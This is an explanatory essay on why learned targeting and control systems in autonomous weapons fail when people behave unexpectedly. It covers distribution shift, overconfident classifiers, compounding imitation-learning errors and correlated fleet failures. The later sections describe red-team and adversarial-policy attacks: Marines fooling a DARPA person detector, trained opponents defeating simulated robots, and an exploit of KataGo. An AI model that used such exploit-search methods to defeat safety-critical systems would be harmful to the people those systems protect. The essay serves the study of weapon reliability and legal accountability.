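# How unpredictable human behaviour affects the reliability of autonomous military systems

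## What does it mean for people to be unpredictable to a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones have existed for a long time, such as landmines and ships' guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Engineers now train much of the software on recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and military interest is spreading from missiles and warships to targets that move among people. A warship looks much the same from one day to the next, but a person may be a fighter at noon and wounded and out of the fight a minute later. In between, that person may run, hide, wave or drive off in a borrowed van.

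### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons select targets. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when a reading matches a stored general description, called the "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific object or person the weapon will hit, and probably will not know the target or the exact time and place of the strike in advance. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. A landmine's target profile, for example, is anything above a certain weight.

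A United Nations group of governmental experts in Geneva has worked on similar wording. Its draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still meets the definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target. At a United Nations session in 2026, the chair explained that a weapon is therefore still autonomous if people give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. For example, software ordered to destroy "tanks" chooses which tanks to attack, and it may mistake something else for a tank.

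With a remotely operated weapon, by contrast, a person picks the target, the moment and the place. Ukraine's armed ground robots work this way. Soldiers fit a turret to an unmanned vehicle and operate it from a distance during an assault, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Decision-support software recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. The ICRC does not treat such software as an autonomous weapon when a human makes the decision, though the distinction is less clear if that person approves whatever the software recommends.

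The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a drone that navigates by itself and locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

### A drone that loses its radio link

One common kind of drone in Ukraine falls just outside that line, but it is a simple first example. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a pilot flying a small drone by radio, using its camera feed. The pilot clicks on a target on the screen, such as a truck. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone flies the last stretch to the truck on its own.

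To do that, the onboard computer has to find the truck in every new camera picture and turn its position in the picture into a movement of the drone. A perception model, the learned part of a system that turns sensor data into labels such as "person" or "vehicle", can find the truck. Engineers train the model by having people label many pictures, then adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. In flight, the model typically puts a box around part of the picture and attaches a label and a score. If a weapon's software labels a farm tractor as a military truck, the error is a false positive, meaning that the system has labelled something a target when it is not one.

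The steering may need only a few lines of hand-written code (if the box drifts left, turn left). Engineers can instead train it, which produces a learned policy, a rule that maps what the machine senses to what it does next. They might let the software practise in simulation and strengthen whatever brought the drone closer to its target. Nobody writes down what the drone should do if the truck stops suddenly and two people jump out. The policy will still produce some movement, and its designers may learn which one only by trying it.

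Simpler tracking software follows a patch of pixels and loses the truck when a shadow or a line of trees changes that patch. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes vision modules for these drones, told the Kyiv Independent that newer networks recognise the target itself, even in shadow, and that they raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Those figures are preliminary and come from the seller. They also count hits on the intended target, not whether the pilot should have selected it. An improvement is still believable, because the older systems made crude errors. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

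### Reliable is not the same as predictable

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability from predictability, two words that people often use interchangeably. Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do, and with what effect, in a given situation. The report also divides predictability into a narrow sense, in which a user knows the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, in which a user knows the outcome.

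The ICRC's best illustration of a reliable weapon with unpredictable effects is the anti-personnel landmine. If 999 of every 1,000 mines explode when someone steps on them, the mines are extremely reliable. They are also predictable in the narrow sense that everybody knows weight sets them off. Yet the soldier who buries one does not know whether an enemy scout will step on it next week or a child in ten years. A loitering weapon that hunts for radars has the same combination of properties. It circles over an area until it detects a certain kind of radar signal, then dives on the source. It may do so without fail, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be standing nearby.

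A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable in its effects. For example, a ship's defensive gun might jam on one attempt in three. If the ship is far from any coast or air route, its crew can still say with some confidence that when the gun fires, it will shoot at an incoming missile, because nothing else is out there.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues against separating predictability and reliability so sharply. He holds that a system must be predictable before anyone can call it reliable, and that both depend on who is using it, much as a dog's owner can foresee behaviour that a stranger cannot. His example, which is close to the ICRC's, is an anti-radiation missile that generally locks on to the strongest radio source within its field of search and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, Wood calls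 this "predictable misbehaviour" and blames whoever fired it into an area containing both.

Much of this disagreement is about what "predictable" means, but the rest is about people. Wood's missile is predictable in the narrow sense, and the ICRC would agree. A competent user can foresee the outcome if they know every transmitter in the area and which ones will be on. But people switch those transmitters on and off. When the user cannot foresee what those people will do, expertise about the missile does not make the outcome foreseeable. In those cases, the ICRC's broader sense of the word is the one to keep.

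Wood and the ICRC agree that reliability and predictability depend on the environment as well as the machine. Wood observes that a rifle that hardly ever jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, so a single score for the rifle is misleading. The ICRC adds that a system that works predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes. For weapons used near people, the people are part of the environment. A success rate of 95% therefore describes how a machine performed around the drivers, pedestrians or soldiers who were present during testing.

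Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that real systems lie between entirely predictable and completely unpredictable, which makes it hard to draft a ban on "unpredictable" weapons. The UN experts' later draft report lists predictability and reliability as separate requirements, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep them.

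### Whose behaviour, and what kind of surprise

Four groups of people can disrupt the use of an autonomous weapon. Enemy fighters are usually its targets and have good reason to avoid it. Civilians live, work and flee in the same places. Operators and friendly troops set the weapon up, supervise it, repair it and sometimes move in front of it. Blanchard and colleagues include friendly soldiers who have no role in running the system among the people it exposes to harm. The fourth group is opposing commanders, who may be hundreds of kilometres away. They have to interpret what the weapon did and choose a response, which its users may predict wrongly.

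Members of any of these groups can be unpredictable in three ways. The first is ordinary variation. The driver of the truck, for example, may speed up, brake, turn into a side road or park under a tree. Drivers do these things all the time, so the training pictures probably contain many examples, and engineers can estimate how often the software handles them correctly.

Suppose villagers are using an abandoned army truck to evacuate their families. The weapon's training data may contain nothing like this. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in is called distribution shift. It can cause learned software to make serious errors, often with no sign that the output is unreliable. An error rate from earlier tests is little help here, because the tests probably left out the same situation.

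The driver may instead know about the drone and try to defeat it. He might hang netting over the cab, park beside a burnt-out wreck of the same model, or leave a wooden copy in the open and drive away. Unlike the villagers, he is searching for whatever works. If one trick fails he can try another, and if it succeeds other drivers will copy it. The ICRC lists deception and countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime settings.

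The boundaries between kinds of unpredictable behaviour change over time. Netting over a vehicle's cab is a trick in its first month, but ordinary variation a year later, when engineers have thousands of pictures of it. The same movement can also belong to different kinds. A man crawling along a ditch may be wounded, hiding, or pretending to be wounded.

The ICRC writes of an "infinite number of constellations of human movement and behaviour" in armed conflict, and concludes that using autonomous weapons against people is difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the law. The legal objection is stronger than the engineering one. A perception model can label a person correctly without having foreseen every posture, just as it can label a truck without having seen every truck. But whether an attack is lawful can depend on something the target does after the user switches the weapon on,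 and the user has to judge the attack's lawfulness beforehand.

### Human control and the duty of distinction

The usual way to handle surprises is to have a person oversee the weapon. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop watches the machine proceed by itself and can stop it. According to the ICRC, a person on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link. The pilot of the jammed drone has lost at least the awareness and the means to step in.

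Blanchard and colleagues allow for autonomous weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop, but under the definition used here, a weapon that cannot fire until a person approves the particular attack is not acting autonomously. Little may separate such a weapon from an autonomous one. Some border sentry guns pick out human targets by themselves and wait for a person to authorise firing, and manufacturers have offered versions that fire without authorisation. It is therefore safer to classify a weapon by the mode it is operating in than by its type.

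Distinction is the legal duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. It also protects fighters who are out of the fight (hors de combat) through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

A perception model that labels people accurately may not help a weapon distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the law requires. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved". A high score for the label "person" doesn't measure how reliably a system makes that distinction.

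### What machines did by late 2026, and what people still did

According to the ICRC, most armed forces still used autonomous weapons narrowly, typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there were no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who could intervene. In an older count, from 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. The ICRC counted 49 of them as autonomous weapons under its definition. Another 50 recognised targets only to advise a human operator.

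McAuliffe reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that both sides in the war field drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to what they hit. People generally still choose the targets. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, she writes, but she thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

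Ground robots carried out 25,143 missions for Ukraine in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to UNITED24 Media. Most of these missions were to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded. A shortage of soldiers is behind the growth. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes front-line units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Commanders of such units have good reason to hand over any task a machine can do.

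Recent reports describe weapons that choose their own targets, so the ICRC's 2019 statement that no weapon in use attacked people without human authorisation is out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that about two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. People had selected the area, but software alone picked out the soldiers. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so using a map drawn by people. Ukrainian intelligence also reports that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a study of Russia's long-range weapons.

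In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, they had chosen "a target category, not a victim". The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. By this account, it did not mistake anyone for a target. The operators had not allowed for people being where the three were, and they could no longer see or steer the drone.

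## Why do learned systems fail when people behave in unfamiliar ways?

A perception model that did well in every test may still mislabel villagers fleeing in an abandoned army truck because of how engineers trained it.

### What training promises

Engineers train a perception model on pictures that people have labelled. For each picture, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the right label, and training makes the average loss over all the pictures as small as possible. The engineers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training. If there are enough of these and they come from the same source as the training pictures, the error rate on them is a good estimate of the error rate on further pictures from that source.

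A low error rate on familiar pictures does not guarantee a low error rate on pictures from somewhere else. Two models can perform equally well on familiar pictures and give quite different answers on an unfamiliar one, because nothing in training favoured one model over the other. An average error rate also hides failures on rare cases within the data. If ten of 100,000 pictures show civilians in a military truck, getting all ten wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to a model's error rate.

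Distribution shift can change the picture or the right label for it. Netting over a truck changes the picture but not the label, so training on pictures of netted trucks should help. A picture of the villagers may look exactly like one of soldiers in the same truck, but the right label has changed. More pictures won't help unless something visible, such as children in the back, distinguishes the two cases.

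Even a change of viewing angle can make a learned system unreliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 report by the news site Defense One, gives US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson's account of a test of an experimental target recogniser. The recogniser did well with a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, but was right about 25% of the time with another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson blamed the training data. Carmakers can fix such gaps by photographing more pedestrians, but an air force may have plenty of overhead imagery and very few pictures of a Russian missile from the side.

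Pentagon figures from 2024, reported by Air Force Times, show a similar drop for Maven, the main US targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since. But missiles and weather are an easier test than people, who may lie down, change clothes or climb into somebody else's vehicle.

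Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that failures of autonomous systems in war will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". That is a little too strong, since engineers can anticipate many kinds of failure, but they can't list every instance. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which targeting software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if they know about it, but if it first appears in combat, they may not learn of it until after shots have been fired.

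### A few unfamiliar encounters can cause most of the errors

Let q be the share of encounters in which people behave in ways the training data did not cover. Let e_in be the error rate on familiar behaviour and e_out the error rate on unfamiliar behaviour. The error rate in the field is then:

(1 − q) · e_in + q · e_out

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of encounters involve unfamiliar behaviour (q), and that the system makes errors in 1% of familiar encounters (e_in) and 40% of unfamiliar ones (e_out). Out of 1,000 encounters, the 950 familiar ones would produce 9.5 errors on average and the 50 unfamiliar ones would produce 20. The overall error rate would be about 3%, with about two thirds of the errors coming from unfamiliar encounters. A test that included only familiar behaviour would have given an error rate of 1%.

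Halving e_in, the error rate on familiar cases, lowers the total error rate only to about 2.5%, while halving e_out, the error rate on unfamiliar cases, lowers it to just under 2%. The share of unfamiliar cases, q, depends on where people use the weapon as well as on its software. If the same drone moves from an empty stretch of front to a town that people are fleeing, and q rises from 5% to 20%, the total error rate rises to almost 9% without any change to the code.

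Real behaviour does not divide neatly into familiar and unfamiliar, and nobody knows q or e_out in advance, so the formula is better for reasoning than for forecasting. Self-driving cars give some idea of real proportions, and they are a useful comparison because their makers must report crashes to a regulator, while armed forces publish little about their failures. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) attributes 33% of self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 to the cars mishandling other people's unexpected actions. Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, says the industry did not anticipate this category of crash when it designed the cars. The figure is a share of crashes, so it can't stand in for q or e_out, and it comes from streets where nearly everyone is trying to avoid a collision.

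### Why the model's confidence can stay high

These errors matter more because the model's confidence score often does not fall when an image is unfamiliar. If it did, the weapon could hold its fire. Simpson called his target recogniser "confidently wrong" because it was right 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

A typical image classifier computes a raw number for each label it has learned. A final step, the softmax, turns these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. Unless engineers have added a label for "none of these", the softmax divides the whole 100% among the labels the model already has. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers. Training widens the gaps for features that separated the labels in the training pictures, perhaps a canvas cover and six large wheels. A truck carrying villagers still has the cover and wheels, so its score for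 "military truck" is still high.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) also proved, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that under very weak conditions a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data. ReLU networks are a common type whose output is a patchwork of straight-line functions of the input. Far enough out in almost any direction, a single straight-line function applies from there on. The raw numbers then change roughly in proportion to distance, and so do the gaps between them. If the raw numbers for "vehicle" and "person" are 2 and 1, the softmax gives "vehicle" 73%. Ten times as far out, they are about 20 and 10, and "vehicle" gets 99.995%.

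The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs get stranger. Rescaling the confidence percentages or rejecting low scores will not catch the problem, because it lies in the raw outputs from which the percentages are calculated. However, the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. A man crawling along a ditch is also not "far away" in their geometric sense. Familiar features in an unfamiliar situation are probably a better explanation for most failures caused by surprising human behaviour.

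Changes to the network or its training can do more. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on random noise, which also lowered their confidence on some unrelated real pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label and proves that the network chooses it for inputs far from the training data. Neither method is designed for cases such as an ordinary-looking truck carrying unexpected people.

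Recent tests on real images suggest that the problem persists in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial scenes with added effects such as simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would still have let nearly all answers through. They also tried standard corrections, including averaging several models, but none fully restored the match between confidence and accuracy. One roughly halved the mismatch under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

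### Small errors that lead to larger ones

The examples so far treat each picture separately, but a learned policy acts many times in a row, and each action affects what it senses next. Engineers often train such a policy by imitation learning, in which they record a skilled pilot and train the policy to copy what the pilot did in each situation.

The recordings contain only the situations that a skilled pilot gets into. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the truck slides towards the edge of the camera picture. The pilot never let that happen, so the policy has no example of how to bring the truck back. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may push the truck out of the picture.

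Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a learned policy's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert's in situations the expert would meet. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, each with a penalty of at most 1 if it goes wrong. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the expected extra penalty would be at most εT. Because one mistake can lead to errors in every later decision, the worst case grows with εT² instead.

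For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of flight at ten decisions a second, εT is 0.1, or one bad decision in every ten flights, while εT² is 10, or an average of ten bad decisions in every flight. The difference comes from the decisions that follow a first mistake. Roughly one flight in ten contains a first mistake, which comes halfway through on average and leaves some 50 decisions that can all go wrong. That gives an average of about five bad decisions per flight, half the theorem's general bound. Doubling the length of the flight doubles εT but quadruples εT².

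Total error that grows with T², where T is the number of steps in the task, is a worst case, and policies often do better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the effect of a mistake depends on how quickly an expert could recover from it. They also proposed a remedy called DAgger. Engineers let the partly trained policy act, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, add those answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data cover the policy's own mistakes, and total error grows roughly with T instead of T² where experts can recover quickly. DAgger worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

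Later work complicates this picture. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary smoothly, as steering does, errors can grow exponentially with time even in a stable system, but that expert recordings with good coverage avoid this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) raises the possibility that methods like DAgger owe some of their advantage to something other than task length.

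For weapons, collecting the data is the harder problem. DAgger requires a partly trained policy to act so that engineers can see what happens next. That is easy in a racing game, but nobody should do it with an armed robot in an inhabited village. Engineers can use a simulator or an unarmed robot instead, if the people in the exercise behave as real villagers would.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how one surprise can lead to another, although it is an imperfect example of imitation learning. According to Cummings, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors to detect her. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings explains this by saying that computer vision "has no memory". That seems too sweeping, since by her own account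 the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead, which would require tracking people's movements over time. But the software evidently did not infer from the collision that somebody might be under the car, and pulling over made her injuries worse.

### People react to the machine

Ross and Bagnell's theorem assumes that the surroundings follow fixed rules, even if the policy's actions lead it into new situations. People don't follow fixed rules, and their behaviour is partly a response to the machine.

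Engineers might train a policy on footage from a high-flying aircraft that nobody on the ground noticed. The footage shows people walking, talking and loading cars. When a small armed drone controlled by that policy comes down the street at rooftop height, the same people run, lie flat or crowd into a doorway. The drone has caused behaviour that is missing from the training data. If it turns to follow whoever is running, they will probably run harder or scatter, and their behaviour will be even less like the data.

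Self-driving cars have a mild version of this problem. When one brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind doesn't expect it and may rear-end it. Cummings puts such crashes at 50% of the California total. Only about 30% of crashes between human drivers are rear-end crashes.

Over weeks and months, people also adapt to what the machine usually does. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". Some of this adaptation is deliberate deception, but civilians adapt too. A farmer who has heard that drones chase moving vehicles may stop suddenly in the middle of a road, which few drivers in older footage would have done.

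Using the weapon raises q in the formula, and retraining on new footage lowers it until people's habits change again. People's reactions to the weapon can also make them easier to predict. Soldiers who know which way an automatic gun turns, for example, will learn to stay out of its arc. But this depends on people understanding the machine and wanting it to work, which is unlikely for an enemy or a frightened family.

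### Identical copies fail alike

If an army buys a thousand drones of one type, all of them may make the same error. Scharre (2016) made this risk central to an argument about safety in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do before an operator can correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long the error continues before someone can stop it.

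Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same faulty seeker. The HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and may be impossible to recall, but it can destroy only one target. A drone carrying several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If the drone needed a person's approval for each shot, that person could stop the attacks after the first mistake.

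For a whole fleet, Scharre adds up the damage potential of every copy in use at one time. The sum matters because the copies do not fail independently. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone fails per day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose that one situation triggers the same flaw in every drone, and that all of them meet it on one day in a hundred. All 100 drones then fail on that day, although the average is still one failure per day.

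Ordinary software has already produced failures of this kind. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. He contrasts this with people, who tend to be "idiosyncratic", so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. The contrast is fair but less sharp than he suggests, because soldiers with the same wrong map can make the same wrong decision.

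In 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo in the United States shared a fault in handling an unfamiliar road situation. On May 18 seven of them drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day. It later recalled 3,871 cars and estimated that all of them had the defect, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

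The problem continued after that, and in November California restricted Waymo's freeway driving because its cars had repeatedly entered work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Most human drivers would guess what the officer was doing even if they had never seen the manoeuvre before.

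One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair every copy. Waymo could also take its whole fleet off the freeways within a day. But a commander can't correct or withdraw drones that are already in the air without a radio link.

### What larger models and broader data change

Engineers can try to reduce these failures in two ways. Broader training data lower q by making more behaviour familiar, and more capable models may lower e_out. There is good evidence that both help. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which larger models with more pretraining data (the general material a model learns from before its specific task) tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar inputs, and their confidence tended to match their accuracy better.

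The breadth of the training data may matter more than how closely the data resemble what the system will see in use. Lehmann and colleagues compared networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two groups did equally well on clear images. On two of the datasets, where every network received the same colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for both groups. Under simulated cloud, it rose to 25 points for the networks pretrained on photographs and 44 points for those pretrained on satellite and aerial images. This is only weak evidence about unfamiliar human behaviour, because the study tested cloud, but it gives some reason to doubt that training on military imagery alone would make a weapon's software more reliable. Every network in the study got worse as the distortion increased,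 so buying from several suppliers may not give an army the variety that Scharre finds in people.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that a robot can copy demonstrations accurately and still fail in operation, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it reaches. Larger collections of demonstrations help to the extent that they add such situations. A thousand more recordings of trucks on an open road would teach a system very little about people jumping out of a truck.

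If better data halve q to 2.5% and a better model halves e_out to 20%, the formula gives an error rate of 1.5%, down from about 3%. If commanders then trust the weapon enough to use it in a busier place, where q is 10%, the error rate rises back to 2.9%. A small drone that has lost its radio link can also only run a model that fits on its own computer, so it may not benefit from the largest models.

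Researchers are also making progress in matching models' confidence to their accuracy. The training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) kept image classifiers' confidence closer to their accuracy than most rival methods did, at every level of distortion tested. *CALIBER* (2026) brought language models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions, although a gap remained.

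A more cautious approach is to train a policy to stop when it can no longer rely on its training examples. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies this for imitation learning and looks for guarantees that hold no matter how much the surroundings change. Stopping suits some weapons better than a car on a freeway, because a drone can often hold its fire and keep flying. However, the method needs recordings from the new setting, and people there may behave quite differently once an attack begins.

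## What happens when fighters set out to fool the machine?

The error rates calculated so far assume that people behave in unfamiliar ways by chance. An enemy fighter who knows a machine is watching will try such behaviour on purpose and repeat whatever fools it.

### Why an average is a poor guide

The example system had an error rate of about 3% overall but 40% in unfamiliar encounters. An enemy who always does something unfamiliar raises the overall rate to 40%. That figure is an average over many kinds of behaviour, and the system may handle some of them well and always fail on others. If the enemy finds one it always fails on, the error rate against him is 100%, even though the error rate in testing is still about 3%.

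Fighters have to search for a way to fool a sensor. Suppose one in 500 ways of approaching it works. A soldier who picks one at random has a 0.2% chance of getting through. An army that can practise safely, perhaps on a captured copy of the sensor, needs about 500 tries on average to find one that works, and then all its soldiers can use it.

### Eight Marines and a robot

Scharre describes a much shorter search in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aimed to give infantry squads robots and sensors that would warn them of people approaching. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre about a trial of the programme's software for detecting people. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day they played against it, and any Marine who touched the robot undetected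 would win.

Eight Marines tried to approach a robot undetected as it stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider. Two somersaulted towards it for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked behind a small fir tree that he had stripped and held in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Root as saying in a book that "not a single one got detected".

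The Marines were acting as a red team, people assigned to defeat a system during a test. They succeeded within a day, apparently without any expertise in machine learning. They had seen that the robot was learning from people walking, so they stopped looking like people walking. Root's story is easier to believe because it reflects badly on his own agency's work.

The trial is still only one anecdote. All eight Marines succeeded, but even eight separate attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and there were fewer than eight because some Marines went in pairs. News accounts of the trial don't include how often the robot detected people walking normally that day, so it is hard to rule out that the detector was simply working badly. They also don't include a comparison with a human sentry, who would surely have noticed people giggling inside a box but might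 have missed a man behind a tree.

Six days of walking is also very little training data. The accounts give no date for the trial, but DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests with Marines in early 2019, when Root was managing the programme. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. The trial is good evidence that narrow training leaves gaps people can find quickly, but it doesn't show how large those gaps are in a current weapon.

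### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how badly a fixed way of playing can do against an opponent who has studied it. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game, v, is the average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent by playing perfectly. If u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays policy σ against policy π, the exploitability of π is:

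max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores -1, so v is 0. Against opponents who choose at random, the program breaks even, as a perfect player would. An opponent who always plays paper beats it half the time and loses a quarter of the time, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.25, but games against random opponents would never reveal it.

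*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains that nobody can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly in a large game, because that means working through every line of play. Researchers instead freeze the policy they want to test and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, so an easy win shows that the policy is exploitable, but a failure doesn't rule out a better opponent.

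A soldier trying to get past a sensor is in something close to a two-player game, and a weapon whose software stays the same between updates follows a fixed policy. War as a whole is not really a two-player game, since civilians are on neither side.

### The robot that lost to an opponent lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents of this kind for simulated robots. In one game, a human-shaped runner had to cross a line and a blocker had to stop it. The runner had already trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker by trial and error, rewarding it only for winning and using less than 3% as many steps.

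The normal blocker had won 47% of games, and the new one won 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It fell and lay in contorted positions, and the runner toppled over without being touched. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner sensed. Hiding the normal blocker's position made the runner do worse, as one would expect.

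Blockers that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner less than 1% of the time. So a system can cope with strange behaviour in general and still fail badly against behaviour that somebody has searched for. Testing a weapon against random behaviour could miss this weakness completely.

The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over loses at once, the trained opponents did worse than ordinary ones against two of three human-shaped robots. They did worse still with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent with fewer moving joints has fewer ways to produce a confusing observation. If that is right, a camera watching a street full of people is hard to protect.

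The researchers also retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A second search then produced a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it. The retraining had still helped, since the new blocker had to physically obstruct the runner to win. But one retrained runner could no longer deal with the normal blocker.

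### A superhuman Go program

Those robots were not very capable, so better training might have removed the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. Their first attacking program won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers wrote a rule to prevent this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They searched again and found a different attack.

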